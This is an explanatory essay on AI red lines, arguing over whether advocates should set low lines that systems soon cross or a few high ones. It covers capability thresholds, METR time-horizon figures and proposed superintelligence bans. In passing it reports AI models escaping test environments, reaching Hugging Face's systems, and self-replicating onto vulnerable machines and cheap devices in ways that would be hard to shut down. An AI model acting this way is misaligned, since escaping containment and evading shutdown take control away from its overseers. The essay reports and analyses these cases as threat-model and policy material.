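# Should AI safety advocates draw red lines they expect to be crossed soon?

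## What an AI red line is and why its height is disputed

An AI red line is a publicly stated limit on what AI systems may do, what they may be able to do, or what people may do with them. Those who set it present it as a limit that nobody should ever pass. Common candidates are helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, and copying from machine to machine without human permission. Karl von Wendt asked what a worldwide ban on "dangerous AI" should contain in *Where are the red lines for AI* (2022), a post on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. He also asked where the tipping point lies between the harmless systems of that year and one that could threaten humanity's existence.

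AI systems have improved a great deal since then, and the best of them have already crossed some of the limits that scientists and campaigners proposed, at least on some readings of those limits. People who agree that advanced AI is dangerous are therefore divided over where to draw the next ones. Some want low lines, close to what AI can already do, which they expect systems to cross within months or a few years. Others prefer a few high lines, far enough off that crossing one would be rare and clearly serious. David Manheim took a harder position in another LessWrong post, *Smokey this is not Nam or already over the red line* (2026), and in its comments. He argued that red lines are great "if, and only if, they have force behind them", and that drawing more of them without that force is at best unhelpful.

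### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, supporters of an international agreement define red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on dangerous or unethical AI uses and behaviours. A red line on uses restricts what people do with AI. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans public social scoring, the rating of citizens by their conduct. Under this ban, an agency can legally own software capable of such scoring as long as it never uses it for that purpose.

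A red line on behaviours restricts what an AI system may do, and so indirectly restricts its developer. For example, *AI red lines*, a World Economic Forum article from March 2025, says that an AI agent must not spy on people through webcams, even when doing so would help it meet a legitimate request. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of the Forum's council on AI contributed to the article.

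Lines on capabilities go further, because they forbid an ability whether or not anyone uses it. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of leading AI scientists, set lines of this kind. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that no AI system "should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses.

The dispute over how high to set red lines is mostly about capabilities. Better technology makes social scoring easier, but a ban on it holds unless somebody decides to break it. Capabilities, by contrast, rise with almost every generation of models, so systems will eventually reach any limit on them, though nobody knows when. Governments have so far mostly legislated on uses, where this problem is smaller. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the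 rules there target uses more than capabilities, while the international debate on red lines concentrates on capabilities and on requiring developers to show, before release, that a model lacks a given dangerous capability.

Russell and his colleagues at the World Economic Forum wrote that a good red line would ideally have three properties. It should be clear, so that the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable. Crossing it should be obviously unacceptable, doing severe harm and plainly violating shared norms. It should also be universal, applying consistently across contexts, places and times. They added that compliance should require real engineering, well beyond a filter on the system's output. They admitted that several of their own examples fall short. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user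 already knows and intends, and defamation law differs between countries.

These properties are hard to satisfy together, which makes it harder to decide how high a line should be. Clarity favours low lines, because researchers can write a test for something a system can nearly do. Obvious unacceptability favours high ones, because an ability that first appears in a laboratory has usually harmed nobody. And a line that its authors expect to replace in two years is hardly universal across time. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) had a similar problem. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk behind it.

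### Thresholds and warning shots

Companies use the term "threshold." *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that 16 companies committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. Several companies have since published frameworks with such thresholds, and the prescribed responses include pausing deployment and tightening information security, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). The thresholds are meant to be measured, but most of their definitions remain qualitative.

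A company that reaches its threshold adds the safeguards and continues, but a red line, strictly understood, does not allow it to continue even with safeguards. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which put questions to experts and the public, therefore treated the two as separate types. In practice the distinction is blurred. Governments at Seoul spoke of thresholds that systems must not cross without effective mitigation, which makes the prohibition conditional.

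A warning shot is a real incident, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger and might move people to act. In the summer of 2026 news broke that an OpenAI model had got out of its test environment and interacted with the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That October 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter asking developers to cut models off from outside networks during tests. According to a Russian-language news report, *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), a University of Toronto professor said that worry about models breaking out of tests had directly prompted the letter, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, did not sign and called the incidents engineering failures that were no evidence of an existential threat. The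 episode had an effect without anyone having to agree on wording beforehand, but nobody had agreed on what it would prove either.

### Who can attach a consequence

Anyone can draw a red line, but far fewer people can attach a consequence to it, meaning an action tied to the crossing, such as a pause, a safeguard or a report, whether planned in advance or taken afterwards. Governments can do so by law. The World Economic Forum article mentions licensing and certification before release, and fines and liability after a breach. Companies can do so for their own products, but they can also change their minds. When six large technology companies signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026, President Trump called it "morally binding". Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* (2026) noted that this is different from legally enforceable. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic,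 Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French campaign group CeSIA replied that the text lacked teeth.

Scientists, campaigners and forum writers usually have no such power. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), CeSIA and two other groups ask governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. They write that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits" and that governments should turn those limits into a common threshold that independent parties verify. The IDAIS scientists also attached a roadmap for governments to their red lines, beginning with compulsory registration of large models and training runs. The Global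 Call for AI Red Lines, the best-known campaign of this kind, also asks governments to act.

An advocate's red line can work only by changing what others do. Advocates control its wording, its height, when it is published, and what they say when a system reaches it. If no government or company then changes its conduct, the crossing goes unheeded.

### Why one reader says "crossed" and another says "intact"

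A red line is crossed when a system meets the line's wording, whether or not harm follows. The same wording can be read in three ways. It can mean that the system is able to do something in a test, where researchers arrange the conditions and often remove obstacles. It can mean that the system is able to do it in the world, against real defences and people trying to stop it. Or it can mean that the system has actually done it outside a test. Someone who reads a line in the first sense can announce a crossing years before someone who reads it in the third, without either being wrong about the facts.

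Many published red lines don't make clear whether a system crosses them by doing something or by being shown capable of it. The World Economic Forum's list words its entry on copying as a behaviour ("AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves"). But the links attached to the list cover both violations that had already occurred and violations that researchers had only shown to be feasible in tests, and the article states that including a line does not imply that any system has crossed it.

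Manheim thinks this looseness is harmful. He observed that arguments about whether AI can replicate keep turning into "does this count?" when they should be about what developers must now do differently. In their exchange, he and von Wendt also meant different things by "red line". For von Wendt it is something a human should not do, such as releasing a model that violates a safety specification. Manheim was thinking at least partly of events in the world, such as a chemical attack carried out with AI help. On von Wendt's reading, a red line can be crossed without harming anyone.

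Tests do not always settle whether a model has reached a red line, even in the narrowest sense. A commenter under the same post reviewed what Anthropic had published about its model Claude Opus 4.6. The model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of autonomy, so they could no longer rule out the next threshold in its framework. Anthropic then asked sixteen technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic followed up with the five who thought it likely or already possible, reported that they had misread the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final count as zero out of sixteen. The commenter objected that the company had not questioned the other eleven in the same way. Anthropic may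 well have reached the right answer, but on that evidence a sceptic and a company employee could disagree in good faith about whether the model had reached the threshold.

Defining a red line with a number would not remove the problem either. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers commit to common limits that they would not pass until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. One measure he suggested was perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He did not name a first limit or a date. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's do. Smaller pieces are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit in a naive comparison. Pachocki left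 room for other measures, and the flaw may be fixable.

### One line at two heights

AI that copies itself is the best worked example of a red line, partly because it is one of the easier dangers to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* contrasts copying, which involves identifiable actions and outcomes, with "power-seeking", where it is hard to tell a system that gathers resources for a harmless task from one that gathers them for its own ends. The essay recommends defining what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case.

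A low version of the line might prohibit any AI system that can, in a test, copy its own files to another machine and start the copy running. A high version might prohibit any AI system from spreading across the open internet and surviving there while people try to remove it.

AI systems have already crossed the low version of the self-replication red line. Some researchers claimed a crossing as early as 2024, and by May 2026 *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) had shown models copying themselves onto deliberately vulnerable test machines. The British government's AI Security Institute tracks scores on a similar ability, which it calls "simplified self-replication", in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

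Evidence on the high version comes from experiments Anthropic published in October 2026, which tested whether models could spread through cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. According to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) could perform the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Stronger models completed it in simplified tests, from which the researchers had removed some security steps. Anthropic forecast that small models would replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

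Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reported that outside experts disagreed about the same experiments. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considered the work an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", and said that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by the prospect of a worm that could improvise ways into new devices. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility was reasonable to consider and its likelihood unknown.

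Martin's reaction is roughly what advocates of high lines fear. Campaigners who had published the low version would have had to announce a crossing in May, when the worst harm was some compromised test machines. But Anthropic argues that a system of this kind would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off. If so, the easy remedies will be gone by the time the high line has indisputably been crossed. Much then depends on the time between the two crossings. Anthropic, an interested party, extrapolates that the high line could be crossed less than eight months after the May demonstration. That is long enough to carry out an existing plan but probably too short to negotiate one. A gap of several years would allow more, but the people who sounded the alarm would look wrong in the meantime.

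Neither side can settle this by refining definitions, but parts of it can be tested against evidence. One question is whether an early line leads to earlier action. Showing that it does would require cases in which a government or company acted sooner than it otherwise would have because a system had passed a low line. Another is whether ignored crossings make people less likely to believe an advocate's later warnings. Manheim worries that they do, and that after enough of them even dozens of deaths in an AI-enabled chemical attack would strike people as one more crossing. Von Wendt granted the danger of numbness but held that ignoring a line, or redrawing it, is itself a signal. Researchers can look for a similar loss of trust in experiments on false alarms. A third question is whether a consequence written down in advance changes what happens at the crossing, or whether companies and governments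 rewrite it once the line is crossed.

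## The argument for low lines that warn early

Supporters of low lines argue that governments need months or years to agree on a rule, pass it and find people to enforce it, while AI keeps improving. A government that waits until a system is plainly dangerous will finish too late. Supporters would rather it start early, knowing that the system that crosses the line will probably look harmless.

### No sign that everyone will accept

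Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), argued against waiting for a sign that nobody can dispute, on the grounds that none will come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference did so only 10 percent of the time. In five out of eight groups of three students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people hide their worry and take other people's calm as evidence that all is well. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone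 knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

In Yudkowsky's view, AI only ever produces ambiguous warning signs. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could reasonably conclude that chess was easier than they had thought. Experts are not much better at reading the signs. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said AI would not score 80 or 90 percent on a test of common-sense reading on which it then scored between 50 and 60. Within a few months, a new system reached about 70.

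Yudkowsky expected people to go on arguing about what the signs meant until very near the end. This is a problem for high lines, because their appeal is that everyone would recognise a crossing as serious. The researchers' silence also suggests that nobody can be sure a line is high when they draw it. But Yudkowsky didn't think low lines would work either. He wrote that there is "no threshold crossed, that suddenly causes people to wake up", and he advised starting work immediately without waiting for any sign.

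Progress may have become harder for the public to see since then. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI progress to a race car seen from the side of the track, where 150 and 400 miles an hour both look like a flash. Each new model now brings large gains, but someone who only reads the headlines sees steady progress. A published line would at least give that person a date on which AI had crossed a specific threshold.

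Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, disputed the idea that people need a fire alarm. She pointed to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a smoke alarm was also sounding, and the people sitting with actors still stayed put. In her account, groups respond to danger gradually. One person mentions a worry, others look into it, and a few accept some embarrassment and make it easier for the next person to speak. Her example was the ozone layer. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that industrial chemicals were depleting it, and several national bans followed without any single moment of alarm. This process can be slow, though, and countries did not sign the global treaty, the Montreal Protocol, until 1987.

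Grace argues that a low line can be useful without convincing everyone, because it gives people who are already worried something to point to besides their own judgement. She also noted that somebody decides beforehand how much smoke should set off a fire alarm and what everyone should do when it sounds. Neither the person who writes a cautious rule long before an emergency nor the people who follow it later look frightened. She advised people who want an alarm for AI to choose measurable benchmarks early, get authorities to agree on what reaching them means and what precautions should follow, and publicise how far away the benchmarks are.

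### Nobody knows where the danger starts

In *Where are the red lines for AI*, von Wendt gave a different reason for starting early, arguing that the threshold for dangerous AI probably lies below human-level ability in most fields. He suggested that a system superhuman at strategy and persuasion might manipulate people into a nuclear war even if it could not recognise an image. By the time AI matched people at everything else, it would already be far ahead of them in speed, memory and access to data.

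He expected grey areas that become more dangerous the further developers go, rather than a sharp border, and he wanted researchers to map them. He listed seven properties that might help, including how many fields a system is competent in, how hard it is to understand, whether it knows that it is part of the world it is planning for, and whether it can change itself. He left out internet access because he thought an AI that would be dangerous with it should count as dangerous without it, just as dynamite is dangerous with no match nearby. He proposed no numbers and said it was unclear whether absolute thresholds exist.

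If nobody knows where the danger begins, a line placed at the best guess will be too high about half the time. One commenter under the post therefore wanted red lines to have a wide margin of safety, to allow for unknown risks and for developers who will cross the lines anyway. Another thought von Wendt was too sure that human-level AI must be dangerous, since a system that only imitated what a skilled person would do next might be no threat. Even if the second commenter is right, the first may still have the better policy. Setting a line too low means losing some credibility and perhaps some useful technology, but setting it too high could do far more harm.

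### How far below the danger the line must sit

A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay suggested that anyone who names a fire alarm for AGI should also say how much warning it would give. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, raises the same problem with the computer scientist's idea of watching for "canaries", early signs that AGI is coming. If the canaries don't appear well before AGI, people should start worrying long before they see one.

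This can be made exact. Suppose danger begins at a level of ability D, institutions need a time T to respond, and ability doubles every d. During the response, ability doubles T/d times. For the response to be ready when the danger arrives, the line L has to sit that many doublings below D:

L = D / 2^(T/d)

The most familiar measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose, purely for illustration, that danger begins when a model has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person one working month, or about 167 hours. Nobody has shown that danger begins there, and task length is only a stand-in for how much harm a system could do.

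| Time institutions need | Doubling time | Doublings in that time | Where the line must sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 4 months | 6 | 2.6 hours |
| 24 months | 7 months | 3.4 | 15.5 hours |
| 6 months | 4 months | 1.5 | 59 hours |

The doubling times are realistic. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, originally estimated seven months for the period from 2019 to 2025. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 131 days since 2023, a little over four months, and 89 days since 2024. At 89 days, the line for a two-year response would be just over half an hour.

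In the January table, the 2.6-hour line (157 minutes) falls between the time horizons of OpenAI's o3, which METR first measured in April 2025, at 121 minutes, and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. A campaigner who published the line that summer would have seen it crossed within weeks. The measurements are imprecise, and GPT-5's plausible range of 117 to 480 minutes includes the line. The range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured that December, is 170 to 729 minutes, entirely above the line.

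Getting from GPT-5's level to 167 hours takes about five and a half doublings. At four months each, that is 22 months, so institutions that needed 24 months to respond were already two months late. In general, if the response will take longer than the time left before the danger, a correctly placed line has already been crossed. This is more likely when institutions are slow and progress is fast. On this argument, an early crossing is expected and does not show that the line was badly drawn.

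The 15.5-hour line did not last much longer. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The warning suggests the best models had reached about that level. The tasks in use that spring could not have shown whether a model had passed the 59-hour line.

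METR released a new version of its measurements, with much longer tasks, on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that needs judgement. METR staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. A 167-hour programming task that a computer can mark is therefore very different from a month of research, and anyone drawing a red line would have to specify which they mean.

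The uncertainty about D matters at least as much. If danger begins at a working week (40 hours), a two-year response and a four-month doubling time put the line at about 40 minutes. If it begins at a working year (2,000 hours), the line is at 31 hours. Someone determined not to be late has to choose the lower line. But if danger actually begins at a working year, the warning will come almost four years ahead, about two years earlier than needed. Manheim's objection to lines that systems cross without consequence is strongest in those extra two years.

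### What the tests miss

Low lines also leave room for errors in the tests. In August 2025 METR's published estimate for GPT-5 was about 138 minutes, below the 2.6-hour line. The January table, with more tasks and different testing software, raised it by 55 percent to 214. Anyone following METR's figures at the time would have announced a crossing only in November, when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 173 minutes on the old method, and would have lost three months of warning.

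Outsiders also see new models late. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks investigating inside Anthropic and found three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. A line that depends on public test results can therefore be crossed months before the public hears of it.

Some of the errors overstate what models can do. The January update cut the time horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a later statistical correction that lowered recent models' figures by up to 20 percent. A cut of that size would leave GPT-5 only just above the 2.6-hour line, at 2.85 hours. METR also says that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that the people it times know less about each task than someone who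 does the job every day. Both differences make a time horizon sound more impressive than it is.

The rate of progress is also in dispute. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), William Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Estimates that include models from the easy stretch may make progress look faster than it will be later, and the line could then sit higher. Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing OpenAI's data on work inside the company. In that data, the length of task that its AI completes 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend in METR's chart implies.

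METR's investigation at Anthropic suggests the opposite. Since October 2025, an index of benchmark scores for the company's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself. The index does not measure time horizons, so the formula cannot use this figure directly. But if the doubling time fell from four months to two after a campaign had published the 2.6-hour line, the line would give 12 months of warning instead of 24. Naam's figures and METR's come from different companies and measure different things, so both could be right. I expect a careful advocate would use the faster rate, because if it turns out to be too fast, the warning only comes earlier.

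### Whether anyone uses the time

All of this assumes that somebody will use the warning. If nobody does, a line that gives two years' notice is no more useful than one that gives none, and it may have reduced trust.

Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect that nobody will respond when AI crosses a low line. According to his "law of continued failure", an institution careless enough to ignore an obvious problem will not suddenly become competent at the next warning. His example was a country that protects bank accounts with nine-digit passwords and will not change its system after thieves steal a hundred million of the passwords. If he is right, governments that did nothing when AI passed one low line will probably do nothing at the next. Grace's examples count against a strong version of this law, because governments did act on the ozone layer, and biologists agreed on precautions for genetic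 engineering after a few colleagues spent some time raising concerns.

Recent evidence is mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. She based that view on a report that took 11 weeks to prepare and covered changes that had begun a year earlier. Time spent detecting that a system has crossed a line also shortens the warning, so it belongs in T. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in 2026 in response to a series of hacking incidents involving AI agents. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. On that evidence, incidents influenced companies more than measurements did, which is one reason some people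 would rather tie a pause to incidents while they are frequent but not yet deadly.

Advocates can do little to change D or d, but they can shorten T. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who proposes to wait for a later sign should have a schedule of what to do and when, and anyone who draws a line should have one too. If a campaign has already drafted the rule, found an authority willing to adopt it and settled who will do the testing, a response that would have taken 24 months might take 6. In the example, with a doubling time of four months, that raises the line from 2.6 hours to 59. Preparation therefore lets advocates draw a higher line, whose crossing would be harder to dismiss, and still leave time to respond.

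## The argument for a few high lines, and the cost to trust

Manheim reviewed the best-known red lines in early 2026 and saw almost none of that preparation. His post covers limits on help with chemical weapons, on AI agents acting online by themselves and on self-replication. He argued that AI systems had already crossed these lines, or had come so close that tests could no longer show whether they had. In each case, by his account, a capability arrived, companies deployed it, and people then argued about whether it counted as crossing the line.

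Online access is his clearest case. People who proposed red lines once wanted to forbid AI that browses, runs code and finishes long tasks without close monitoring. Companies now sell such systems, with approval prompts that users can turn off. Nobody announced that the limit had been dropped, but the discussion moved from whether to allow such access to permissions and monitoring. In the comments, Manheim told an old joke about reservoir managers who respond to low water by "restructuring the baseline", which means moving the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign down five feet.

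He concluded that advocates need "lines with teeth and political enforcement" or should stop drawing them, because each ignored line makes the next one less useful. He also feared that the public would see even a deadly chemical attack as one more crossing. The case for drawing only a few high lines is based on both concerns.

When commenters asked what might work, he said that governments should become able to monitor the most capable systems and shut them down if that later proved necessary. They would not have to shut anything down yet.

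Manheim's examples show that unenforced lines did not restrain anyone. It is harder to say whether they also did damage, because governments might have done just as little if campaigners had kept quiet. His claim that each ignored line weakens the next depends on how people learn, and he argued for it on the grounds that it is plausible.

### Von Wendt's reply

Von Wendt, whose 2022 post Manheim had used as an example, pointed out that he had asked how people could decide when to stop and had not proposed any specific lines. In his view, failing to hold a line is a reason to define it better and agree on it more widely. He argued that societies depend on rules that people break, from the Ten Commandments to tax law, and that people don't conclude from a murder that criminal law is unnecessary. He also thought that people who are optimistic about controlling AI need to know where the point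 of no return is, because they have to be right at that point.

The comparison with criminal law is only half convincing. Police investigate murders and courts punish them, so one murder does little to suggest that the law has no force. Manheim complains that AI has something like a criminal code with no police. Von Wendt largely accepted this, and agreed that advocates need enforcement most and that too many ignored lines do harm.

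He also wanted the lines to be rules for developers' decisions, such as how much computing power they may use in training and which safety tests they must run, and he distinguished these from alarm signals. A regulator can enforce such rules before anything has gone wrong. Both men would therefore welcome a few legal limits on developers, but they disagree about what to do while no government is willing to pass them. Von Wendt would keep drawing lines, and Manheim would stop until he could see a path to enforcement. Another commenter suggested that lines nobody can enforce may still build the political will for ones that governments can.

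Manheim asked which red lines would be left to enforce by the end of 2026. One commenter's quick answer was some limit on recursive self-improvement, some limit on AGI, and artificial superintelligence.

### A ban on superintelligence

The clearest example of a high line that advocates have proposed is a ban on developing superintelligence, which usually means AI that surpasses people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. In late 2025 a coalition of AI scientists, Nobel laureates, politicians and religious leaders called for such a ban. It would last until scientists agree that the work can proceed safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it, as the Labour peer Lord Hunt explained in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. These conditions make the proposal strictly a moratorium, though one with no obvious end.

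The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, to Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Andrea Miotti lists both in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He runs ControlAI, the British non-profit that has done most to turn the demand into legislation. He objected to the slowdown that Amodei and other company heads had called for in September 2026, because it would still lead to superintelligence. He would leave the rest of AI alone, including its uses in defence and science. That is a large part of a high line's political appeal, because most people who build or use AI today would have to change almost nothing.

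Hunt cited two precedents. Britain set standards for in vitro fertilisation in the 1990s, he argued, before the technology had fully developed, and 98 percent of countries have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. Neither is a close match for a ban on superintelligence, which nobody has seen. Doctors were already using IVF when Britain regulated it, and armies had used chemical weapons for decades before countries agreed to the treaty.

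On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons, drafted by ControlAI, that would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. It would also create a framework for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources that could contribute to building such a system, and would promote an international ban, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. It had already said that it had not ruled out narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

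The bill is unlikely to become law. Sobel brought it as a private member's bill, without government support, and such bills very rarely succeed (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The Commons had listed its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November, but the debate probably did not happen. On 18 November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a different, upcoming debate as the first on the subject.

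The American version goes further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 and 24 September. Companies that broke the ban could face dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In November the House and Senate versions were still in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Democrats had by then won both chambers in the midterm elections, as Landes noted in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Their majorities could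 help a later version, but bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January. President Trump has also dismissed the need for guardrails.

The British government has adopted some of the campaigners' language. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that nations must "draw a line in the sand" on human control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that he named recursive self-improvement as the tipping point. He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" whose guardrails include human control, openness about risks and independent checks, none of which is a prohibition.

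It is hard to know how much of this the campaign caused. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords was already urging ministers to prevent superintelligence on British soil and to champion a treaty against it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Little followed until AI agents broke out of their test environments that summer. Miotti himself gives much of the credit to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who resigned in September with a warning about extinction. The letter from the 70 parliamentarians came three days later, but it could only come that fast because ControlAI had a bill ready for them to support.

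Neither bill has any force yet by Manheim's standard. Still, a ban that fails in Parliament does less harm than a line that AI systems cross. The failed ban shows people that politicians won't act this year, but it doesn't get them used to living with what it was meant to prevent.

### How clear the line is, and how much time it leaves

Supporters of high lines expect everyone to recognise when one is crossed. That depends on what superintelligence means, and its opponents have not agreed on a definition. ControlAI defined it one way in its draft bill and another way in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a proposal for a power to switch off AI systems in an emergency. Accounts of the definition in Senator Sanders's US bill also differ. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* quotes a summary with a lower threshold than the one The Standard later reported.

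| Version | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| British bill, from Mondaq | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the human authorities concerned |
| Kill-switch amendment, from ControlAI | AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability |
| Summary of the American bill, from MeriTalk | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so |
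| House version of the American bill, from The Standard | AI that surpasses people across most fields, or that can destroy or disempower humanity |

The difference between "match" and "surpass" is large. Someone could argue that the best models of 2026 already match people across a broad range of tasks, in which case systems would already have crossed the supposedly high line. "Surpass across most fields" is further off, but somebody still has to decide which fields to count and how to test performance in them.

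The British wording avoids counting fields by looking at what a system could do to the state. Its weakness is that the definition Mondaq quotes does not require the system to act by itself. In late November a cyberattack took some Department for Work and Pensions services offline, and Burnham said that AI tools had enabled it, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Investigators did not know who was responsible, and people may well have directed the tools. A lawyer could still argue that a model able to cripple a ministry can already "render ineffective" a human authority, though the damage might not be serious enough to qualify. ControlAI's amendment contains the word "autonomously", so it would exclude the case if people had directed the attack.

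Vagueness in a red line matters less while every existing system is clearly below it, and a government can make the line more precise by giving someone the job of applying it. A Commons committee recently listed the lack of defined "unacceptable harms and risk thresholds" among ten weaknesses in British safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants ministers to set the limits and a new regulator to enforce them.

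A ban on superintelligence that applied only once superintelligence existed would be useless, so lawmakers have also had to put lower lines beneath the high one. The American pause would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a figure the new department would adjust every year. GPT-4 probably passed that level in 2023. The British bill also covers precursors to superintelligence. These lower lines would have the force of law, so crossing one would lead to an inspection or a halt instead of a press release.

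The other objection to high lines is that by the time one is crossed, it may be too late for anyone to act, which is why some advocates prefer low lines. Burnham told MPs that the AI Security Institute believes, without being certain, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. His compact is due to be signed in November 2027. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would double three times before then, and recursive self-improvement could make progress even faster.

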